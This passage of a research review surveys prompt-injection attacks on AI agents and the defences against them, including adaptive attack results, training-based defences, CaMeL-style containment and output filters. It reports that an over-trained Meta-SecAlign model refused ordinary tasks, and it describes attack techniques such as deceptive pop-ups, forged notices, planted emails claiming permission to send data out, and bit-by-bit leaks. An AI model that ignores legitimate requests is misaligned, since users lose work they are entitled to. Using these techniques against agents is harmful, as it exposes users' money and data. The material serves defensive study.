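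*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. However, the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable, so part of the rise comes from easier targets.

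Other researchers kept to static tests. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, October 2026) trains a model to behave on a poisoned input as it would on the clean one. This cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% for one of Google's Gemma models and lowered ordinary performance by only one point. In its description of the threat, the paper states that the attacks are static and chosen independently of the defended model, but the abstract reports a substantial fall in successful injections without repeating that limit. One of the researchers works at Google DeepMind, whose staff had helped to write the criticism of such tests a year earlier.

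Testing was further behind for web agents, which operate websites for a user. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that developers typically evaluate these agents' defences against fixed attacks. In their benchmark, the attacker controls a pop-up on a web page. It looks like an ordinary sign-in notice or security check, but its button leads to a harmful address that does not appear in a screenshot. A language model rewrites the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the targeted defence's responses.

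The attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's goal, such as typing into a fake sign-in page or downloading a file. On average, it succeeded 91.87% of the time across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% of the time across eleven for agents that also read the page's code. Fixed tests had therefore missed a weakness, but part of that weakness is that agents can be deceived, since the pop-ups contain no visible order to do anything harmful and a hurried person might click on them too.

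### PIPETTE

The most encouraging result comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the group behind the June study. The paper examines how developers use automated attackers to train their models, as OpenAI did for Atlas. One would expect a more successful attacker to produce a more robust model.

Training a model against a stronger attacking tool often does not make it more resistant to new attacks. One tool, PISmith, broke Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks, and another, RL-Hammer, on 33.39%. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three new attacks still succeeded against the model 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of four such comparisons. This is probably because a tool that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished,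 keeps rewording it, so the model trains on thousands of rewordings of a few tricks.

PIPETTE rewards the attacker for new methods as well as for success. A language model describes how each successful injection redirected the agent, and software condenses these descriptions into a list of basic techniques. The attacker earns extra reward when an injection works in a way the listed techniques don't explain. The training also teaches the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request.

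The results show that static tests miss successful attacks. The static column gives the average success rate of five fixed attacks on AgentDojo. The adaptive column gives the success rate of a search like the one Nasr and colleagues used, with about 250 tries on each of 40 task pairs.

| Base model | Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13.48% | 17.5% |
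| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSecAlign | 0.81% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.71% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 47.29% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.24% | 10.0% |

A developer using static tests to choose between PIPETTE and SecOPD, another training method, would see no difference. Under the adaptive search, SecOPD failed on 12 of the 40 pairs and PIPETTE on 2.

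PIPETTE's own figures need some caution because the test used only 40 pairs. According to Help Net Security, the team chose these pairs because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, which makes the test harder. If they were a random sample of such pairs, 4 failures out of 40 would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 24%.

The attacker was also weak. It ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues say that an attacker with a larger budget may do better. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on only 17.5% of the pairs without any defence and 12.5% with MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues used a much stronger model to do the rewriting and broke a larger version of MetaSecAlign 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B completes only about 40% of its ordinary tasks, so some attacks on it may have failed because it couldn't carry them out.

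The PIPETTE paper separates two meanings of "adaptive", in which an attacker either knows how the defence works or revises an attack by querying the target repeatedly. The searches were adaptive only in the second sense and used public prompts with nothing specific to PIPETTE, so this test also fell short of the toughest ones. Knowing how MELON worked raised attackers' success rate against it from 76% to 95%, so the most important next step is to test PIPETTE against attackers who have studied it.

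### Why static tests lasted

Researchers used fixed attacks partly because adaptive ones take many more model runs. Running a single static attack on the 420 AgentDojo cases takes 420 runs of the agent. An adaptive attack with 250 tries per case could take 105,000, and it also needs one model to rewrite the attacks and another to judge them. He and colleagues called adaptive runs on all 420 cases "prohibitively expensive" in their June study, so they used 40. Gradient attacks can take even more queries. The best-known version sends 256,000 to the target to optimise a string of 20 tokens.

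Shared benchmarks also encouraged testing against fixed attacks. AgentDojo gave researchers a common set of tasks, an automatic judge and ready-made attacks, so they could easily compare a new defence with older ones. Adaptive attacks differ for every defence, which makes results harder to compare. But defence builders can see the ready-made attacks, and many train their models on similar templates. A low attack success rate may then show only that the model has learned the templates.

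Publication habits probably mattered too, although nobody has measured how much. Nasr and colleagues point out that the inventors of a defence are often the best people to find its weaknesses. Inventors gain little from doing so, since a paper that reports a 2% attack success rate looks better than one that reports 96%. Researchers who studied adversarial images had learned to expect adaptive attacks, and they had reliable programs that could generate them with little computation. No comparable program existed for language models, so reviewers could not ask for the same strong attack in every paper. Some researchers used automated attacks, but they took them from earlier work and ran them on small budgets without adapting them to the defence.

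Companies did the same. Among the evaluations that reuse fixed prompts, Nasr and colleagues cite xAI's model card for Grok 4, from August 2025.

### Would better tests have produced better defences?

A test only shows that a defence is weak, and somebody still has to build a stronger one. The web-agent results give this objection some support, because attacks still succeeded about 92% of the time a year after the October 2025 paper. But a year is a short time to develop new defences, and most of the defences in that benchmark were not built to withstand adaptive attackers.

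The reply is that false confidence misdirected effort. Developers also use attacks to train models, so a poor set of attacks leads directly to a poor defence. The best evidence comes from the PIPETTE experiments, which kept Qwen3-4B and the reinforcement learning method the same and changed only the set of training attacks. The worst-case attack success rate fell from 47.5% with PISmith's attacks to 20.0% with PIPETTE's. The sets also differed in size, so variety may not account for the whole improvement. Scores on fixed attacks can also mislead people choosing between defences, as the SecOPD comparison shows, and people buying filters.

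False confidence from static tests explains the slow progress in research, and the trust some buyers placed in filters, better than it explains the decision to ship browser agents. The companies that launched those agents were not fooled by the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both told customers that attackers could still get through, and by late 2025 both were using their own automated attackers. Willison and the National Cyber Security Centre had not believed the low attack success rates either. Nobody has estimated how much work went into defences that adaptive tests would have ruled out, or what the researchers would have done instead.

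If weak testing was a main cause, better testing should first narrow the gap between the attack success rates that developers publish and those that independent attackers find. The rates themselves should then fall, because developers will be training on realistic attacks. An attacker with a stronger model and full knowledge of a defence like PIPETTE should succeed somewhat more often than before, but still far below the 92.5% rate against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B. If the rate returns to about that level, better testing will have exposed the weakness without helping to fix it.

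Web agents offer a second test of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark lets developers find attacks that their older tests missed. If new defences trained against such attacks still fail about nine times in ten when outsiders adapt their methods to them, something other than testing is causing the failures.

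## Would a boundary inside the model have been enough?

Suppose a developer in 2022 had given a language model a perfect boundary between instructions and data, so that text marked as data could never act as a command. If the missing-boundary explanation is right, that would have solved prompt injection. If the judgement explanation is right, attackers would have planted false information instead of commands, and agents would still have done what the attackers wanted. Nobody has built such a model, but several groups have built partial versions, and their results provide evidence about both explanations.

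### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to teach a model to rank instructions by their source. System messages had the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own output and tool output. The researchers changed only the model's training and relied on the role tags it already received.

"The Instruction Hierarchy", a 2024 OpenAI paper, describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it fitted the higher-ranked ones. Some training examples split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the privilege levels, and the model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. For indirect injection, a second model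 learned to write commands into search results, and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer as it would have without them.

The training improved resistance by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including commands in the output of tools other than the browser. The trained model refused more often than the untrained one on two sets of harmless requests designed to look suspicious. The researchers didn't adapt their attacks to the trained model, and they expected that powerful attacks would probably still work.

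*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking to five levels, and notes that no published method had gone beyond three or four. But the labels are only as reliable as the code that assigns them. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because training gives any text under a privileged tag more influence over the model. In the copy-and-paste attack that Greshake and colleagues described, the tag correctly shows that the user sent the message, but not that a stranger wrote it.

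### Reserved markers and preference training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a design close to the two slots that Willison wanted in 2022. The developer sends the prompt and the data separately. A small program joins them with markers made of reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that could imitate a marker.

The researchers then trained a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Half of the training examples were ordinary. In the other half, they hid an instruction from one example in the data of another. The training minimised

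−log p(y_w | x)

where x is the input with the hidden instruction and y_w is the right answer to the real prompt.

With StruQ, hand-written injections succeeded less than 2% of the time on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The success rate fell from 97% to 9% for an attack in which another language model rewrites the injection over about 100 queries, but only from 97% to 58% for the gradient attack. The StruQ paper therefore reported a serious failure of its own defence a year and a half before Nasr and colleagues broke it completely. According to the paper, StruQ suits programs that call a model, but not chatbots, because people are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are data.

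An overlapping group kept the markers and changed the training. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that StruQ had shown the model the right answer but never the wrong one. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The loss is

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

where y_l is the answer to the planted instruction, π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy from before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model makes y_w more likely and y_l less likely than the copy did. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack.

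| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Another of the group's tests suggests that the boundary is less reliable than these rates imply. The researchers asked Llama3-8B-Instruct to rewrite sentences more clearly, and the sentences were themselves instructions. In 50 cases checked by hand, the model treated the sentence as text to edit 16% of the time without SecAlign and 52% of the time with it. SecAlign helped, but the model still failed to treat the sentence as data in about half of these cases. The training may be part of the reason, because it rewards the model for ignoring a planted instruction rather than for processing it as text.

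*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports a cruder failure. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. When the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these examples, it learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, even when that was the user's request. Asked to read a landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer. It completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. Its attack success rate was 0%, at least partly because an agent that takes no action can't carry out an attacker's instructions. After the researchers moved half of the planted instructions to the start of the data, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time.

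Attackers who adapted their methods did much better against this family of defences. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MetaSecAlign nearly every time, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes attacks on StruQ and SecAlign tailored to the models' architecture. SecAlign's developers had already said they did not consider it a complete solution on its own.

### Marking every token

The markers in StruQ and SecAlign stand at the edges of a passage. The words inside it have the same vectors that they would have anywhere else. Segment embeddings instead mark each token. In *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), every token x has a privilege level h from 0 to 3, and the model starts from the sum

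E_tok[x] + E_seg[h]

where E_tok is the usual table of token vectors and E_seg holds one extra vector for each level. The model learns the extra vectors during instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches it to follow instructions.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates each data token's vector by a fixed 90 degrees. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The word "forward" in an email then starts out with a different vector from the same word in the prompt. An attacker can't undo this by typing anything, because the application decides which tokens are data.

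The researchers trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples with no attacks, so that any gain would come from the marking. To measure separation, they put an unrelated instruction into either the prompt or the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction when it was in the prompt and ignored it when it was in the data. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that had only text markers.

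The next table gives average attack success rates for the six models, calculated from the rates for each one.

| Planted instructions in | Text markers only | Segment embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (BIPIA benchmark) | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Code (BIPIA benchmark) | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| Data like the training examples (StruQ benchmark) | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| Data unlike the training examples (StruQ benchmark) | 45% | 51% | 36% |

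Segment embeddings barely helped. ASIDE helped on average, but unevenly. In the third row, ASIDE cut the rate from 47% to about 8% for Qwen3 8B, but the rate for Llama 2 7B stayed near 44%.

ASIDE also provides causal evidence, which the role-probe research lacked. Zverev and colleagues kept the text of a planted instruction the same but gave its tokens the unrotated vectors that mark instructions. The model obeyed it almost twice as often. At least in a model built this way, the internal mark of who wrote a passage affects whether the model obeys it.

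Marking text as data does not by itself stop a model from following instructions in it. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly in the first layer, and later layers kept most of that separation. Yet planted instructions succeeded between 4% and 47% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary instruction tuning had not taught the model not to follow instructions in text with the rotated mark, though adding training like SecAlign's might. All these benchmarks used fixed attacks in single exchanges, so they don't show how ASIDE would do against an adaptive attacker or inside an agent.

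### What the impossibility results leave open

Pant and colleagues exempt some designs from their theorem, including any with a tag that an attacker can't write and that survives every layer. They cite ASIDE as an early example, which seems too generous. Their argument that finite training can't cover every wording also applies to ASIDE, and although its tag is hard to forge, data still enters the same attention sums as instructions.

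Two of their other exemptions are more convincing. In one, separate networks process instructions and data, and pass information only through a restricted channel. In the other, the attention mechanism blocks data from the steps that choose actions. But the model still has to use the data, so a workable design must pass on the information without giving the data authority to instruct the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* listed this as an open research problem in June 2026.

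A different result concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) argues that no wrapper D can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged, so D(x) = x for every safe x.
- It makes every output safe.

A prompt is safe if its harm score is below a threshold τ. If the space of prompts is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, some series of safe prompts converges to a prompt b whose score is exactly τ. D leaves each prompt in the series unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves b unchanged, even though b is not safe.

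The result doesn't cover systems that reject some prompts. It also treats prompts as points in a continuous space, whereas real text changes in discrete steps, so b may not correspond to anything a person could type. Finally, it doesn't cover a boundary inside the model.

Pant and colleagues' definition of security lets a model's decisions change with the meaning of untrusted text, and this is the most important detail for the disagreement between the two explanations. An agent that pays whatever account a notice names would meet their definition, so an agent built on a design the theorem doesn't apply to could still pay the account named in a forged notice.

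### A forged rent notice

The rent request that SecAlign's model failed to answer is a good test of whether a perfect boundary would be enough. The user asks an agent to read the landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment accordingly. Suppose the rent is $1,200 a month, the agent can change the payment, and an attacker can get a document into the folder of notices.

| What the attacker's document contains | What a perfect boundary does | Result |
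|---|---|---|
| A command to send the user's savings to an outside account | Stops the text from acting as a command | The savings stay where they are |
| A false statement that the landlord has a new bank account | Passes the statement on as information | The attacker receives the rent |
| A false definition under which "rent" now includes a $900 deposit | Passes the definition on as information | The user pays $2,100 |

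In the last two cases, the only command comes from the user, not the attacker, and the agent has to get the amount and the account from the notices. A real notice about a new bank account could have the same wording, so a boundary that blocked the forgery would also block the real notice. The two differ only in whether the landlord sent them. To find that out, the agent would have to check the lease, look at where the document came from or ask the user.

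Defenders of the missing-boundary explanation can reply that this is ordinary fraud rather than prompt injection. If prompt injection means only planted commands, a perfect boundary solves it by definition. But the user would still lose the rent, and a company that sells an agent to pay bills has to care about both fraud and planted commands.

### When data has to give instructions

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions found in data. If the user says "do what this email asks", the email's instructions gain the user's authority, and a boundary that blocked them would make the agent disobey the user. Suppose the email asks the agent to book a room and to send the guest list to an outside address. Whether the user meant to allow the second step depends on who the sender is, what the meeting is for and what the list contains, so the agent can't decide it from a label on the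 email.

Wallace and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They wrote that a model should follow a web page's instruction to click for a basketball score if the user wants the score. They also wrote that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be safe from prompt injection but much less useful. Even so, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool outputs, and left a more selective rule for later.

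OpenAI made the fullest case for the judgement explanation in March 2026. It argued that when an attack looks like ordinary persuasion, spotting it is as hard as spotting a lie, and often has to be done without the necessary context. It compared an agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes mislead the worker, so the employer caps refunds instead of expecting perfect judgement.

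The comparison with people is the strongest argument for this explanation. A clerk who receives an invoice knows that it came from outside the company and that the supplier can't give orders to staff. The clerk has the boundary that language models lack, but may still pay a forged invoice.

The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams misleading. There are at least two reasons to agree. Clerks don't send a company's files to a stranger just because an invoice contains an instruction to do so, but agents have done very similar things. Clerks also differ from one another, while millions of people may use the same model, so a message that works on it once can work again elsewhere.

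OpenAI's own example also supports its argument less than it seems to. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing when the user asked it to research the day's emails about new employees. The planted email read like a routine follow-up from a colleague, but it also said the assistant had permission to send an employee's details to an outside address, and told it to do so. A perfect boundary would have given no authority to that claim, or to the planted commands that EchoLeak and the attacks on Comet, Cortex and Cline depended on. It would have stopped most of the attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products.

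Attackers used commands because commands worked, so this record is weak evidence of what they would do if commands stopped working. The pop-ups that usually fooled web agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests are better evidence, because they contained no visible order to do harm.

A boundary would still make attacks much harder. An attacker who can only supply false information can succeed only if the user has already asked for something worth corrupting. A false claim in a stranger's email could spoil a summary of the user's inbox, but it couldn't make the summarising agent forward the mail to someone else. A perfect boundary would probably have been enough for tasks like summarising, but it would not have been enough for paying bills, approving refunds or doing what an email asks.

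### What the 2026 fall in success rates shows

Models getting better at telling where text came from, using better judgement, and memorising attacks could each have lowered the attack success rates that developers reported in 2026. The published rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they mostly count planted commands that succeeded.

In the smaller models, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the model can tell where text comes from. SecAlign's version of Llama 3.3 70B reached 0% by ignoring whatever came last. MetaSecAlign looks better. It was trained only on general instructions and data, yet attacks succeeded less often on agent tasks it had never practised, which suggests that it learned something general about the data slot. But it failed almost completely against adaptive search, so what it learned was easy to get around. Wallace and colleagues' gains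 on unfamiliar tools are also weak evidence, because the same model wrote both the training attacks and the test attacks.

Some evidence supports better judgement as a defence. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT send secrets from a conversation to a third party fail because its safety training leads it to refuse. Such a refusal could depend on what the action would do, regardless of who asked for it. PIPETTE trains agents to check each action against the user's request. Neither approach requires the model to know who wrote the text.

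The fall probably comes from a mixture of better judgement and memorised attacks. The evidence is weakest that models have become better at perceiving where text comes from. This is a guess, but researchers could test it without seeing inside the models by running the same experiments on an older and a newer model from one developer. The table shows how each kind of improvement would affect the newer model's behaviour.

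| Experiment | Better perception of source | Better judgement | Memorised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a harmless, unrelated order in the user's message, then in a tool's output | Follows it only in the user's message | Ignores it in the tool's output because it doesn't serve the request | Follows it in both places unless it resembles a known attack |
| Plant a false fact, with no command, in a document the task depends on | Believes it as often as before | Questions it more often | Believes it as often as before |
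| Ask the agent to do what an email asks, and include one step the user would not want | Does both steps or neither | Does only the wanted step | Does both unless the unwanted step looks familiar |
| Use a kind of attack invented after the model's training | Resists if it relies on commands | Resists if the action makes no sense for the task | Fails about as often as before |

The false-fact experiment needs the most care. Some forgeries can't be detected from the documents an agent sees, so the fair comparison is with a careful person who has the same documents. Researchers would also have to include real notices, since an agent could otherwise pass by rejecting every change of bank account.

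A more direct test of the two explanations would compare two models that differ only in whether they have ASIDE's marking. Researchers would train both to ignore commands in data, give them tools and tasks such as paying rent, and let attackers adapt to each model, using planted commands or false facts. If the missing-boundary explanation is right, the marked model should lose much less money than the unmarked one. If the judgement explanation is right, attackers should turn to false facts, and both models should lose about the same amount.

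## Were safer designs available, and what did they cost?

The missing-boundary and commercial-pressure explanations differ on whether vendors passed over a working remedy. No model had an enforced boundary, but containment doesn't need one. Willison published a containment design in April 2023, and researchers had published stronger ones by the time OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025. Whether these designs count as a remedy depends on which attacks they stop and how much they reduce an agent's usefulness.

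### Two models and a controller

In Willison's design, the model with the tools is called the privileged model and the one that reads untrusted text is the quarantined model. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
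2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

Willison's design let the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only if code could verify it, as with a choice from a fixed list of categories.

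He also listed weaknesses. A user might paste in text from an attacker's website, and the privileged model would trust it. A poisoned summary might persuade the user to copy private data to an outside site. A single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness two years later. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes. Text planted there can make it return the attacker's address, so the controller sends the document to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted that this was a flaw in his design.

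### How CaMeL tracks where each value came from

The DeepMind researchers, led by Edoardo Debenedetti, published their own design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models but adds a record of where every value came from. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, it takes these steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder to it.
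2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, they record the value's sources and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
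5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and the labels on its arguments. A policy for sending mail might allow known addresses and ask the user about any others.

Text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the email was opened. If planted text changes the address, the label shows that the address came from the email, and the policy can stop the call.

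CaMeL would also help with the forged rent notice from the previous section. A policy could require the landlord's account to come from the user, so the agent would question a new account number in a notice. But it would also question a genuine change of account, and the user would have to find out which notice was real. The forged definition that adds a $900 deposit to the rent is harder to catch, because the user asked the agent to take the amount from the notices, and a policy that allows this would also allow the wrong amount. CaMeL leaves these judgements to the user and whoever writes the policies.

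### What CaMeL costs

In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL with GPT-4o completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks, and no attack succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports these results alongside 83.0% for its own undefended GPT-4o agent, so CaMeL completed about a third fewer tasks. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more, 54.5% against 50.0%, because attacks hijacked the undefended agent more than half the time. The comparison is rough, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used its developers' figures.

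Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL and several other defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. All of these defences use ordinary code to enforce the limits, but that code relies partly on what the agent's model writes. The table shows results averaged over the 15 models.

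| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy on what the agent may do | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of the planned tool calls | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | An expected sequence of calls, and a checklist for their arguments | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
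| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A list of calls, which code checks against the user's request | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and developers pay by the token. Much of the extra cost came from failed programs. CaMeL gives the model up to ten rounds to repair a program that won't run, and each round adds model calls. The model Granite-4.2-8B still had no working program in 68% of runs because it returned no code.

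CapLite uses the tools' descriptions to identify which arguments matter, such as recipients and amounts. It allows a call only if the user's request states those values, so no policy depends on the model's skill. It is cheaper than the other defences but completes less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. One reason is that a short list of calls can't repeat a step for every record or choose the next step based on earlier results.

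These figures overstate how many tasks are lost by running CaMeL on the strongest models, which write better programs. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the share of runs that produced no working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest to 3.3% for the largest, although Xu and colleagues found no clear trend across all 15 models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL on five models and found that the reduction in completed tasks tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest.

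Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed a much simpler alternative, in which a second model removes suspicious text from tool results. It also stopped every AgentDojo attack and completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. On these figures, a developer would have little reason to choose CaMeL. But the filter's result comes from fixed attacks, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves call weak, and it depends on a model recognising malicious text, while CaMeL's protection against added steps does not. Weak tests may therefore have made containment seem less worthwhile than it was, which is one way the weak-testing explanation could account for slow adoption.

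### Attacks that get past CaMeL

CaMeL's developers wrote that it does not fully solve prompt injection. It trusts the user's request, so it can't protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into that request. People must also write and maintain its security policies and answer the confirmation requests these trigger, which they may soon approve without reading.

An attacker can also change the content of a step that the program allows. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, an attacker who plants a calendar entry can't change the recipient but can change the message.

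CaMeL's protection has a further gap when agents call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies switched on, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. A planted command in the applicant database passed safely through two of the agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications, which treated that message as its user's request. Besides sending the summary, it emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with each agent protected separately, so the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap. An extended CaMeL, which passes data between agents through a separate channel, reduced the rate to zero.

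CaMeL's interpreter has leaked information too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a flaw in which a program changes something public only if a secret has a certain value, so anyone who sees whether the change happened learns one bit of the secret. A program can repeat this any number of times.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't express rules that span several calls. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket an agent opens to be closed eventually. A check at the moment of the call can also come late, after the agent has done many steps that it then has to abandon. *CaMeLoT* therefore also checks the whole program before it runs.

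### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* they asked which useful agents people could build safely. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to follow this rule.

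| Pattern | How it works | What a planted command can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only something like yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
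| Two models | Willison's design | Change a value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the content of a step the program allows |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion, but not the reply |

An agent loses little usefulness under these patterns when its task is narrow. A shop's customer-service bot may only need to fetch the link to a customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password, so a fixed list of actions is enough. The agent loses more when it has to decide what to do from what it reads. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in a project's description file. Programmers routinely ask coding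 agents to do this, and it is impossible if the design prevents the file from influencing which actions the agent chooses.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's simplest rule for builders, from June 2025, is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. He named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three when researchers found the EchoLeak vulnerability. Willison (2026) argues that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to remove without making the system much less useful.

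The rule only protects against data theft, so an agent that can't send anything out can still obey an injected command to delete its user's mail. The rule is also harder to follow than it sounds, because links, images and approved websites can all carry data out, as the flaws in Superhuman and in Claude's web tool showed.

Developers can also check the system's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine set-ups on a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets. A second model attacked the chatbot with ten messages a round, revising them according to the replies. All the defences that relied on the model or on screening its input eventually failed. A rule in the prompt against revealing credentials failed at round 49, and a warning placed both before and after the user's message failed at round 277.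 The two set-ups with an output filter, which was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program used nearly the same test. The scoring program counted a leak when a secret or a long phrase from the prompt appeared in a reply, and the filter blocked replies on nearly the same basis. Both would probably have missed a secret disclosed in disguised form. The secrets were also fixed strings known in advance, and no such list exists for an assistant that reads mail. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying defences. The study still supports the claim that a model shouldn't be the only safeguard for its own secrets, and it offers developers a simple precaution, keeping passwords out of prompts.

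### Lockdown Mode

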